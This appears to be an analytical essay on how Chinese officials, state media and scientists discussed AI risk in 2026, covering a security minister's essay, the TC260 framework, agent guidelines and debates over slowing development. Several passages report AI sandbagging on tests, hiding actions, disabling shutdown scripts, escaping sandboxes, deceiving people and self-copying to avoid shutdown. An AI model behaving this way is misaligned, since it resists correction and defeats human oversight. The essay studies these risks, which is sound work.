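Chen runs the Ministry of State Security, which spies abroad and deals with political threats at home. He published his essay under his own name in China Cyberspace, a magazine that the CAC manages. Bloomberg called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about AI, in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Chen's six risks, in his order, were:

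1. **Political security.** "Hostile forces" could use deepfakes, AI-generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Chen called this a direct threat to China's political system and ideology. He warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest, according to SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay from a Washington think tank.
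2. **Cyberattacks.** Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and AI attackers face AI defenders. He saw a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information. Chen also blamed careless Chinese users who process sensitive material with foreign AI products, in the passage quoted by HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*.
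4. **Technological monopoly.** Countries with a lead in AI invoke national security to blacklist companies, control exports, dominate industry standards and build closed-source ecosystems.
5. **Social governance.** Laws and ethical rules lag behind the technology. Opaque algorithms and corrupted data may amplify existing prejudices, and automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, as the Hong Kong news service etnet summarised the passage.
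6. **War.** The side with better algorithms can see, judge and strike more precisely. Chen's example was the US-Israeli war with Iran, in which he said AI had gone from a supporting role to a key one.

The harm usually comes from people: propagandists, hackers, spies, careless users, rival governments and foreign armies. Only the fifth risk partly concerns faults in AI systems themselves, namely bias and unclear responsibility. The list does not include human extinction. Chen feared Mythos because somebody could aim it at a Chinese power grid. The next day, TC260 described an agent that starts an attack without anyone ordering it.

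Chen called for firmer Party leadership, closer coordination between agencies, earlier warning of risks and a supervision platform for AI security, but did not propose slowing AI development. He also wanted the authorities to publish regular guides to the risks for companies and government departments. According to SCSP, he also called for tighter control of data and online information, and stronger domestic technology.

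Some commentators took the essay to represent Beijing's overall view of AI safety. Puel (2026) wrote in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, the introduction to a French translation, that the Party worries most about AI's effect on its political control. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read the essay as setting a red line before the US-China talks on AI later that month. According to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, Gao thought that Beijing would approach those talks as a contest rather than a shared humanitarian mission, and would not give up data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement.

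Gao may be right about Chen's ministry, whose job is to look for enemies. The essay is weaker evidence about the government as a whole, because the regulator that runs the magazine also guides the framework. Chen may not have been answering the Americans. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. Chen's essay appeared online a day later, but it was also in the magazine's eighth issue of the year, so he had probably finished it before he could have read Amodei's. Bloomberg saw no sign that the timing was coordinated and noted that Chen did not mention the calls to slow down.

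### Human control and Party control

The framework is about an AI system that stops obeying anybody, while the essay is about AI that obeys the wrong people or spreads information and unrest that the Party cannot manage.

A model can fail on one count and pass on the other. Suppose a chatbot answers every question about Taiwan as the censors would like, but deliberately does badly when it detects that it is taking a hacking test. The Party would have no reason to object until the chatbot hacked something, but the developers would already have lost part of their control over it. Now suppose a foreign propaganda office uses a deepfake generator that follows every instruction and stops on command. Chen fears this kind of system most, even though people fully control it.

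Chinese officials don't divide loss-of-control risks and political risks between agencies. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the CAC, listed five security challenges from AI. The second was that "extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险) was emerging, and Wang pointed to agents that had escaped sandboxes and attacked real systems. The fourth included illegal content that disrupts public order, and the fifth was "technological hegemony", meaning export controls and hostile test reports on other countries' models. *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (光明网, 2026), on Guangming Daily's website, carries the statement in Chinese. The English version, Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, omits the word "extreme" and Wang's call for a high degree of vigilance. Someone who read only the English version would therefore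 think the CAC was less worried about runaway AI than someone who read the Chinese.

TC260 also combines the two concerns. It lists supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in AI, in the same chapter as models that refuse to shut down. OhmyNews also found that the 2026 edition mentions "cognitive warfare" and threats to ideological security, and that its appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty.

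The Party's concerns dominate the rules already in force. Chan (2026) argued in *China is scared of AI* that those rules mostly address political and social risks. Chan wrote that Chinese companies do work on recursive self-improvement, but have less computing power than their American rivals and believe that any takeoff is a long way off, and that policymakers seem to agree. The preface to the 2026 framework is somewhat at odds with that view, since its drafters say that self-acceleration has already begun to appear. But Chan's claim is about what officials do, so the preface's wording doesn't disprove it.

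Officials may also feel that they could handle a runaway system. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, Lily Kuo suggested that Beijing could respond by shutting the system down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. Few governments could do this faster. But the plan works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the system is running on machines within China's reach. Models that hide their actions and disable shutdown scripts, as in TC260's box, might not be noticed in time, and an AI that copies itself, as in the 2024 scenario, might spread to machines China can't reach.

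Sacks writes that censorship and Party control are central to Chinese AI regulation, but that the frontier risk report and the passages on agents that resist shutdown show other concerns too. Sacks therefore objects to the idea that Americans want to protect humanity while China protects only the Party. SCSP accepts that people in China work on frontier risks but says they have far less institutional power than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The two accounts are compatible, because Sacks is describing what officials and their advisers discuss and SCSP is describing who wins when priorities conflict.

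The two aims often need not conflict, because one measure can serve both. Most new AI models for the public must already go through registration and government tests before release. These mainly check that the models' answers comply with censorship rules, but they could also test whether a model obeys a shutdown order. Giving every agent an identity would help operators find and stop one that was out of control, and help the police find whoever was running a thousand fake accounts. Chen's supervision platform could detect both a foreign influence campaign and an agent that was attacking servers without being instructed to.

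Other measures address only one of these risks. Labels on AI-generated videos, for example, do not help stop a model that resists shutdown. Some of Chen's priorities could make a runaway system harder to contain. If an escaped agent crossed borders, engineers in several countries would need to exchange technical records quickly, but an official who heeded Chen's warning about leaks might refuse to send them.

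### What is binding

None of the three September documents creates a legal duty for companies.

| Text | Issuer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, all editions | TC260, under CAC guidance | Guidance; later standards or regulations can make parts of it compulsory |
| Frontier AI risk report, September 2026 | Authors linked to the CAC | None |
| Chen's essay, September 2026 | The state security minister, in a signed article | None for companies; it indicates his ministry's priorities |
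| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | The CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry | Official policy for developers; not a law |
| Standard on AI agent safety | Still in draft in September 2026 | Mandatory once in force |

TC260's framework consists of principles, risk categories, countermeasures and advice, and the 2026 edition has no chapter on penalties. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in a Georgetown University database, gives the first edition an "enacted" date, which can make the framework look more like law than it is. According to OhmyNews, the framework's contents are supposed to reach companies through national standards, then detailed rules for each industry, then firms' own procedures.

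The May 2026 guidelines on agents come closest to an official instruction about loss of control. The three agencies told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. They also listed corrupted data, manipulated algorithms and "operational loss of control" as security risks. The last of these is much narrower than the framework's scenarios. An agent that deleted a company's files and ignored an order to stop would qualify, even though humanity would not have lost control of AI. Reuters wrote that the guidelines "require" these steps but mentioned no penalty for ignoring them.

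A mandatory national standard on agent safety would go further. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Its effect would depend on details such as whether a company must prove its agent can be stopped, who runs the test and what happens to a product that fails.

Some binding law already applies once AI has caused harm. Sacks reports that in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court ruled that the makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injury and property damage. A hospital might therefore win compensation if a stray AI agent wiped its records, which gives developers some reason to be careful. But compensation would not remedy a permanent loss of control over an AI system, and as of December 2026 no binding Chinese rule appears to require developers to test for that danger or prevent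 it.

Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. In November Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the intelligence services, called for faster lawmaking on the front page of Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), Fu wrote that institutions were lagging behind technology. Fu cited the dangers of deepfakes, manipulation of opinion and biased algorithms, and made proposals that included stronger central Party leadership over national security and a national network that would use AI to detect threats.

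## State newspapers and Party journals

In February 2026 the state-owned newspaper China Daily published a scientist's argument for slowing down superintelligence development. In September its editors attacked three American executives who had proposed slowing down, and in November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. The articles conflict less than their headlines suggest, because some of the writers were discussing whether superintelligence is dangerous and others were discussing who gets to restrain it.

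### "Better slow than sorry"

The February article came from an interview that Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, conducted with Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China Daily published excerpts on its website on 12 February, in an opinion section called "From the Press". It left out Peng's questions, so the article reads like an essay by Zeng. In their introduction, the editors mentioned an open letter from some months earlier, supported by some pioneers of AI, that called for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence.

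Zeng begins by defining AGI as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, and superintelligence as something closer to a living thing. Superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and develop its own consciousness. People would often be unable to understand what it thought or did, so they would have less control over it. Zeng worries because nobody knows whether it would be "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent".

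In his account, a system could cause a disaster without malevolence if its goals differed even slightly from human values, because its abilities could magnify the difference until the consequences were catastrophic. For example, a weak system that runs a city's traffic lights with slightly wrong goals will cause jams until an engineer corrects it. A system that could outplan every engineer and official in the city might prevent the correction.

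Zeng thinks developers can handle present-day problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking their own models and strengthening the defences. He is much less hopeful about superintelligence. Developers currently give models human values through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Zeng writes that this will "likely prove ineffective for superintelligence". His earlier point about incomprehensible behaviour suggests why, since people can't usefully rate a plan they don't understand.

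Zeng would prefer a system that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism itself to one that follows rules people impose. This is the weakest part of his argument. It relies on superintelligence becoming self-aware, but a system might outperform people or pursue the wrong goal without self-awareness. Developers would also have to find out whether the system's empathy was real, which could be difficult because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, as the standards committee TC260 reported seven months later. But Zeng's case for caution doesn't depend on this proposal, because if nobody has a reliable way to make superintelligence safe, that is a reason to go more slowly.

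Zeng says that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for all of humanity would take global collaboration. He wants an effective international institution to coordinate AI governance, and he wants governments to build on the scientific panel and governance dialogue that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. In his view, countries with advanced AI, the United States and China alike, have a greater duty than others to prevent reckless development while there are no rules. He also opposes lowering safety guardrails for fear that they will make a model less capable, and he concludes that it is better to "slow down a bit" than to rush for quick success and end up in an irreversible situation.

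Neither newspaper adopted this conclusion. China Daily disclaimed the views in its editor's note, and Peng was conducting an interview, not writing as the "commentator from this newspaper" who represents senior leaders. The readers were mostly foreigners, and Zeng's praise for China's governance initiatives would have suited editors who wanted to present the country as responsible. But they could have done that without printing a recommendation to slow down, so the interview shows that the recommendation was acceptable in a state newspaper in early 2026.

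### The quarrel over pacing

Pacing means slowing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Over the weekend of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for pacing and for tighter curbs on Chinese model makers so that the United States would keep its lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed the slowdown. Chinese officials and editors replied within days, objecting mostly to what Amodei said about China.

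In a 14 September editorial, China Daily called the executives' push "self-serving", according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times. The editors wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" and compared the proposed coordination among the three companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. They also argued that American restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, and that the Americans were therefore moving on to restrict software.

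The tone changed near the end, where the editors said that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and that the two governments' planned dialogue on AI safety was an opportunity for practical work. This suggests that the editors did not think the danger was entirely an American invention.

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. Global Times was harsher, attacking Anthropic's "Cold War playbook".

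People's Daily joined the discussion on 16 September with a Zhong Sheng column, a format that made the comment prominent but probably not authoritative. The column said that AI is not a "monopoly of great powers" and "must not become an arena for zero-sum ...", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI is not a ‘monopoly of great powers’, China’s top newspaper says* (2026).

Most of the column, as Reuters reported it, was about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Earlier in the year the White House had accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. The writers replied that American companies extensively distil Chinese models, and that Washington calls distillation "industry standard practice" when Americans do it and an "attack" when Chinese companies do. They argued that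 the United States had turned an ordinary technique into a national security issue to secure a monopoly. They contrasted this with China's support for open-source models, which American companies can use too.

The Zhong Sheng column is therefore only indirect evidence of what Beijing thinks about pacing. It appeared in the same week as the other replies and makes the same complaint about exclusion, but a government could hold every opinion in it and still favour a slowdown. It also probably had a different audience from the February interview. American officials were due to meet their Chinese counterparts the following week, and the column said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional" discussions. The line about great powers makes more sense as an appeal to countries that have no frontier laboratory, since China is one of the two leading AI powers.

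Much of the September criticism was about exclusion, and would not have applied if Amodei had proposed that American and Chinese laboratories slow down equally, with inspectors checking both and no new curbs on China. China Daily's remark about the club and its complaint about restrictions spreading from chips to software would not have made sense. The distillation dispute would have continued, but it would have had little to do with the slowdown.

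"Fearmongering" is harder to explain in this way, because Guo was criticising the warnings as well as the terms. The word implies that the speakers are exaggerating or exploiting a danger, but it doesn't imply that there is none. That same week, Guo cited TC260's new framework as proof of China's efforts, and the framework's drafters shared some of Amodei's worries.

The charge of self-interest also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a true warning. But it gives readers a reason to dismiss the warning, and some Chinese engineers already had. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a blog post of 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu wrote that everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI, and that Anthropic's control of it would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb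 before the Allies. The state-owned financial outlet Yicai covered the post sympathetically, as did the technology sites Huxiu and 36Kr. Commenters dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism.

Liu expected AI to match or surpass his own specialised programming within six months to a year, and said he kept working only because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He objected to who would own these systems. China Daily made a similar complaint, but it was worried about China's access to AI rather than ordinary people's, which was Liu's concern.

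None of the reported official replies contained an offer to slow down on fairer terms. The objection to exclusion may be sincere, but a government that intended to refuse even an equal slowdown could also find it useful. The September exchange doesn't show which is true, because the Americans had proposed an unequal slowdown.

### American doomsday warnings in Chinese

A few days before the quarrel, a national newspaper's website covered the same danger much more neutrally. On 10 September, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers. In *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, David Cowhig (2026) translated the headline as "U.S. Researcher Issues 'Doomsday Warning'", followed by the statement that AI could destroy humanity in the future if it got out of control.

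The reporters credited the American news outlet Axios. They wrote that the researchers had "chilling concerns" and had warned that AI could destroy humanity within this decade. They added that the researchers did not describe an imminent high-level threat, but believed AI was advancing far faster than expected and might be heading towards a stage at which nobody could control it. The headline gave the date only as "in the future".

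At least in the translated opening, the reporters did not ridicule the researchers or accuse them of wanting to hold China back. A news report about foreigners is less significant than an editorial, but it does show what editors thought they could show the Chinese public. A headline about the end of humanity was evidently acceptable, even though State Security Minister Chen Yixin was about to publish an essay that put AI-generated political rumours first among the dangers it listed.

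The story may have been acceptable partly because it was about Americans. A reader could finish it believing that a reckless company in California might kill everyone, without wondering whether a company in Hangzhou might do the same. Reporting a danger abroad, unlike admitting one at home, would not put pressure on Chinese regulators.

On 10 September, Global Times reported on Anthropic employees who were afraid of what their industry was building. Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive cited similar dangers and asked for curbs on China, and Global Times attacked the company in an editorial. The timing suggests that the newspaper objected to the proposed curbs more than to the warnings about AI.

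This comparison has two weaknesses. News reports and editorials usually differ in tone, whatever their subject. ChinaTalk's *10 Takeaways from Q3* also reports that after the Hugging Face break-in in July, Chinese state media described American safety warnings as a hypocritical conspiracy and wrote of "the American disease". Their hostility to such warnings may therefore predate Amodei's essay, and it didn't stop editors from reporting an extinction warning straightforwardly.

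### *Qiushi* on an intelligence explosion

*Qiushi*, whose readers are mainly officials and Party members, had published two quite different articles on AI earlier in 2026. In May, Yu Xiaohui, head of a state research academy, cited Xi's view that speeding up the development of new-generation AI was a strategic question for China. In July, the journal published a commentary on the dangers of AI, "Let technology forever be a tool of humans" (让技术永远成为人的工具), under the pen name Wen Ping (文平).

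Wen Ping mainly criticised the belief that algorithms can and should run business, society and government. In this account, if AI decides who receives information, resources and opportunities, and the public can neither understand nor question its decisions, people become "data nodes" and society becomes a testing ground. Wen Ping attributed the danger to people who hand over their judgement to machines, and did not mention superintelligence or human extinction.

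In the commentary, Wen Ping cites Marx's view of machines as tools that extend human abilities, and concludes that AI remains "materialized labor" and an extension of human intellect however complex its design. On this view, AI can do harm if people misuse it or depend on it too much, but it would not have aims of its own. Zeng described superintelligence in almost the opposite way five months earlier. Wen Ping's remedies are also conventional: better laws, ethics reviews, clear duties for companies, and public education in how AI works.

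*Qiushi*'s article of 16 November went much further. According to jacquesthibs, a writer on the forum LessWrong, it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The idea that AI could develop its own goals is hard to reconcile with Wen Ping's claim that it is only a tool.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 had already asked in September for timely action on risks to "human survival and development", but its readers were engineers, lawyers and other regulators. A provincial Party secretary who never reads that committee's documents might well read *Qiushi*.

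#### Explosion or burst?

The Chinese readers who prefer "intelligence burst" can point to *Qiushi*'s use of 爆发 instead of the usual 爆炸. If the writer meant a burst, the passage could describe a rapid increase in AI's abilities from any cause, such as many new chips, not just recursive self-improvement.

The word 爆发 alone doesn't show whether the warning means an intelligence explosion. 爆发式增长 is a common Chinese phrase for "explosive growth" in sales or users, so translators often render 爆发 as "explosive" even in business reporting. The rest of the warning is better evidence, because it discusses AI with its own goals and a threat to human survival. Those are standard topics in writing about an intelligence explosion, but a writer would not normally raise them when discussing a boom in chatbots or factory robots.

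Senior Chinese scientists had also known of the idea for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI co-written by Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory. Gao and his co-authors wrote that an AGI system might improve itself recursively until it far surpassed human cognitive abilities, in an intelligence explosion. A *Qiushi* writer looking for an expert's account of the danger could have used a Chinese one.

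"Intelligence explosion" is therefore the better translation, but this one word does not show that the journal had endorsed a detailed theory of recursive self-improvement. The disagreement over "explosion" and "burst" also matters less than it seems to, because the sentence ends with a threat to human survival in either translation.

#### Does it signal a change in policy?

The main reasons to treat the article as a signal are where and when it appeared. The Party's theory journal published the warning after Xi's July remarks on loss of control and TC260's September framework, and three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. A leadership about to discuss guardrails with the Americans might have wanted officials to understand why.

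The journal's schedule is a more ordinary explanation for the date, though. *Qiushi* comes out twice a month, normally with one issue mid-month, so it would have published something just before the summit anyway. China's record of the meeting was short and added little to what Trump had said about guardrails. It gives no sign that Xi used the journal's language with Trump.

As jacquesthibs notes, some people may read the warning as the journal's own view and not as a shift in policy. The post's summary credits the warning to the journal without naming an author, so it may have come from the editorial department or from one scholar whose concerns the editors thought worth publishing, and neither would require a ministry to act.

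According to jacquesthibs, the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing AI development, although Zeng had in February. This omission matters more than the uncertainty about the article's author. If the journal's editors thought AI might end humanity and wanted policy to change, they would presumably have asked for a major restriction, such as a limit on training the largest models. An article that describes the danger without calling for such a restriction is compatible with the existing policy of rapid development and better monitoring.

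Analysts looking for changes in the Party line usually wait to see whether other official writers repeat a new phrase. An early article to compare is Fu Xiaoqiang's, which ran on the front page of Study Times about ten days later. Fu told officials to prepare for the worst possible scenarios, but his examples, according to Hoje Macau, were deepfakes, biased algorithms, and a cyberattack or false news story that sets off a chain reaction through the economy. He also wrote that competition over security was shifting from equipment to algorithms.

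Fu was writing about national security in general, including biotechnology and finance, and had no particular need to mention an intelligence explosion. His omission is therefore only slight evidence that Party writers were not expected to repeat the *Qiushi* language. If that language appears in a speech by Xi or a State Council plan, the November article will look like an early sign of a new policy. As of early December 2026, the article is better evidence of what the Party lets its theorists discuss than of what the government will do.

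### One view or several?

The dates do not fit a change of view across the official press. Zeng's interview, the earliest of these texts, expresses some of the strongest alarm and is the only one that clearly recommends slowing down. If editors had been growing steadily more worried, his argument should have appeared towards the end. If they had turned against talk of catastrophe in September, *Qiushi* would probably not have published its warning two months later. *Qiushi* did go from describing AI as a tool in July to describing AI with dangerous goals in November, but two articles are too few to show that its editors had changed their minds.

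The outlets' different subjects and readers explain more. China Daily's editorial and the Zhong Sheng column dealt with foreign policy and had foreign readers, while *Qiushi* raised the threat to human survival with officials. After that warning appeared, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* still described Chinese discussion of AI as "more clear-eyed" than American discussion. An analyst might suspect that Beijing urges foreigners to stay calm about AI while warning its own officials.

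China Daily doesn't fit that theory, because it published both Zeng's fears and the attack on the American executives for the same foreign readers. The general Chinese public, meanwhile, could read about AI destroying humanity in a Global Times report. The kind of text explains the differences better than the outlet does. Scientists, technical drafters and theorists wrote about what AI might do, while editorial writers and the foreign ministry dealt with American proposals to restrict it. The Party need not have ordered this division, since newspapers everywhere send science questions to scientists and leave diplomatic quarrels to their editorial writers.

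Chinese officials and editors probably believe both that advanced AI could become dangerous and that the United States should not use that danger to decide who may build it. These views are consistent, because a government that feared losing control of AI could also fear depending on American companies for it, and might see American control as the more certain danger.

The views don't have equal weight in practice. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that Beijing acknowledges the danger but wants to catch up with the United States first. Chen called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" in the same essay that listed its threats. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told reporters that they were months or more behind the Americans and that an existential threat seemed distant. People who believe this can accept nearly all of Zeng's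 argument and still think the Americans should slow down first because they are ahead.

They may also rank the dangers differently. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* argues that Beijing has a "more immediate nightmare" than rogue AI: people using the technology to tear society apart. Her evidence is Chen's essay, and a security minister could be expected to put social stability first. But the *Qiushi* article does not contradict her. Its author could regard an intelligence explosion as the worst thing AI might cause and still spend next year's budget on countering deepfakes, which already exist.

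## Chinese scientists and scholars

Chinese researchers make several arguments about superintelligence. In February 2026, China Daily published Zeng Yi's argument for slowing down, and some senior scientists share his fear of extinction. The head of a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai wants safety research to advance as fast as capability. Other researchers think general intelligence will need machines that act in the physical world. Philosophers disagree about whether a superintelligent system would still be a tool.

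Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay based mostly on Chinese-language speeches and articles, gives a good reason to doubt that Chinese scientists talk about safety for show, as foreign readers sometimes suspect. Many of the speakers were addressing Chinese audiences on Chinese platforms, and nobody promoted their remarks in English, so they would have been a poor way to mislead foreigners. Researchers do avoid contradicting the Party, and some may want to look farsighted, but they have considerable freedom to say what they think where the leadership hasn't settled on a view.

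### Can people control a superintelligence?

Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and long term. In the long term, he worries that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons" to protect humankind, and he said doing so may take decades. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American advocacy institute that was looking for encouraging statements. Zeng's long-term worry can be illustrated with a factory owner, who has a reason to keep workers alive and reasonably healthy because the factory needs them. A system that could run its own power stations and repair its own hardware would not need anyone, so it would protect people only if it had some other reason to.

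Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, has focused on deception. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he warned in another statement that MIRI quotes. If he is right, developers can't rely on a model's good behaviour in tests, a problem that the drafters of China's safety framework acknowledged in 2026. But at the World AI Conference in July 2025, Yao also said that people everywhere could live better lives if safety governance was done well, according to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

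Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 that he saw no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain", since machines could work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves recursively. He hoped that it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that he might be too optimistic. In 2021 he co-wrote the paper about AGI risks with Gao Wen and others. He and his co-authors considered giving a machine human values through evolutionary algorithms, in which many variants compete and the most successful survive. They judged that this would be extremely difficult and turned instead to copying an entire human brain, which has its own problems. Logogram found the paper muddled, and parts of it are, but it shows that prominent Chinese scientists had looked for a method of control and not found a practical one.

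Huang expects AI to match people in everything they can do by about 2045, and to be far faster than them. He has asked what will be left for people to do by then. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, but in 2025 he argued for better defences instead, saying that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. This makes sense for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find and repair flaws. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because a defence that could stop a superintelligent system might have to be about as intelligent, and its developers would then have two systems to control. Huang's academy has not produced much safety research.

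Zhang Bo, who helped found the field in China and also works at Tsinghua, has said that if people want machines to become intelligent, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. On this view, Xi's demand that AI stay "always under human control" would limit how intelligent it could become. But Zhang wants people to restrict machines that surpass them. In 2022 he told a conference that people had already lost control of neural networks whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI safeguards, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but he was making similar points about unreliable systems before ChatGPT existed.

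### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of China's best research on dangerous capabilities in AI models. He wants safety and capability to progress together, and he calls this the "AI-45° Law".

The name comes from a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. If the two increase equally, the line climbs at 45 degrees. A flatter line means that capability is increasing faster than safety, an imbalance Zhou often complains about. He introduced the idea soon after METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, published a similar graph, and he may have borrowed it from METR.

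The picture is clear but hard to use as a rule. Suppose a laboratory starts with a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 20. If both rise by 10 points a year, the laboratory is moving at 45 degrees, but after five years its scores are 100 and 70, and safety is still 30 points behind. To close the gap, safety would have to improve faster than capability for a while. The axes also lack agreed units, so a company could turn a shallow line into a 45-degree one by choosing an easier safety test or stretching the vertical scale.

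Taken literally, the law would require AI capability to stop advancing whenever safety research stalled. But Zhou has mostly asked for more safety work, which would not be enough if some safety problems can't be solved that way. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. A single line on Zhou's graph could average the two and hide the lack of progress on loss of control, the more serious problem.

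Zhou and his colleagues have also proposed a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". On the lowest rung, developers train a model on examples of good behaviour. On the middle rung, they can inspect and correct the system. On the highest, the system reflects on its own actions and keeps refining its understanding of human values. Logogram objects that several items on the ladder, such as understanding a model's internal mechanisms, are research goals rather than finished techniques. If Yao is right about deception, developers would also have difficulty knowing whether a system on the top rung was reporting its reflections honestly.

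### Why a body might slow things down

Many Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone will lead to general intelligence. Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, and became founding director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is the best-known advocate of the embodied approach. His slogan is "small data, big tasks" (小数据,大任务). Language models learn to predict what comes next from an enormous amount of text. Zhu wants a system that learns from far less data by pursuing goals in an environment and observing the results, as a child learns that a glass breaks by dropping one.

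Hannas and colleagues describe how state-backed institutes are trying this in Wuhan. One group, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the technology company Huawei, supplies AI to the city's factories, hospitals and laboratories and uses their work to improve it. Another, from Peking University, has built a "large-scale social simulator", a three-dimensional virtual society with millions of simulated people. The developers give the AI values that motivate it to explore its surroundings and keep what it learns within limits acceptable to the Party. They expect each round of use to make the system more intelligent and therefore more useful. The institutes want to extend the work nationwide.

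This is also a self-improving loop, but it would probably be slower than one involving only software. A software-only intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside a data centre, limited mainly by computing power and the length of each training run. A robot has to wait for objects to fall and motors to turn. If learning to pack fragile goods required a million ten-second attempts, one robot would take about 116 days. A thousand robots could finish in less than three hours, but somebody would have to build, house and repair them.

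Progress through robots would also be easier to see than progress in software alone. A company with a thousand robots buys motors and sensors and rents warehouses, and its staff see the accidents. Outsiders can already follow Wuhan's projects through conference speeches, newspaper reports and counts of participating companies. In a software-only intelligence explosion, they might notice little apart from a data centre's electricity use. A scientist who expects general intelligence to come through robots can therefore reasonably expect some warning, and may see less need for a way to halt development in an emergency.

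The expectation has weaknesses. Simulations can run faster than real time, so a good enough simulator would remove much of the delay and most of the visible hardware. Once one robot has learned a skill, engineers can copy the software to every other robot of the same design. China is also not relying on embodied AI alone. Hannas and colleagues note that large models still receive a significant part of its AI investment, and the Institute of Automation builds one itself.

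A more basic problem is that an intelligence explosion might not require general intelligence in Zhu's sense. An AI system would need to be very good at AI research, which people do mostly at computers. It could be bad at packing glasses and still design a better successor, which might then learn about the physical world much faster than people expected. Even if Zhu is right that full human intelligence needs a body, China could get little warning of a software-only explosion.

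### Would it still be a tool?

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, rejects the assumption that superintelligence is the last step on a continuous path. In the usual picture, narrow AI becomes general AI, which becomes superintelligence, and at each stage people have a better tool. In a 2025 article in the journal *Social Sciences in China*, Yang compared AI's development to a rock that has cracked but not yet split, and identified three breaks in it:

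- **A technical break:** AI turns from a tool into an agent that acts for itself.
- **A philosophical break:** it becomes a knower, with knowledge drawn from machine experience that no human body could have.
- **An existential break:** it changes the conditions of human life so deeply that it might end human civilisation or force it to start again.

In Yang's example, a person who throws away a broken calculator owes it no explanation, but a superintelligent system about to be switched off might freeze in something like fear, copy itself elsewhere, or talk the person out of it. Yang adds that a superintelligence might not be a single machine, since many agents working together could form a collective intelligence and might conspire to avoid supervision.

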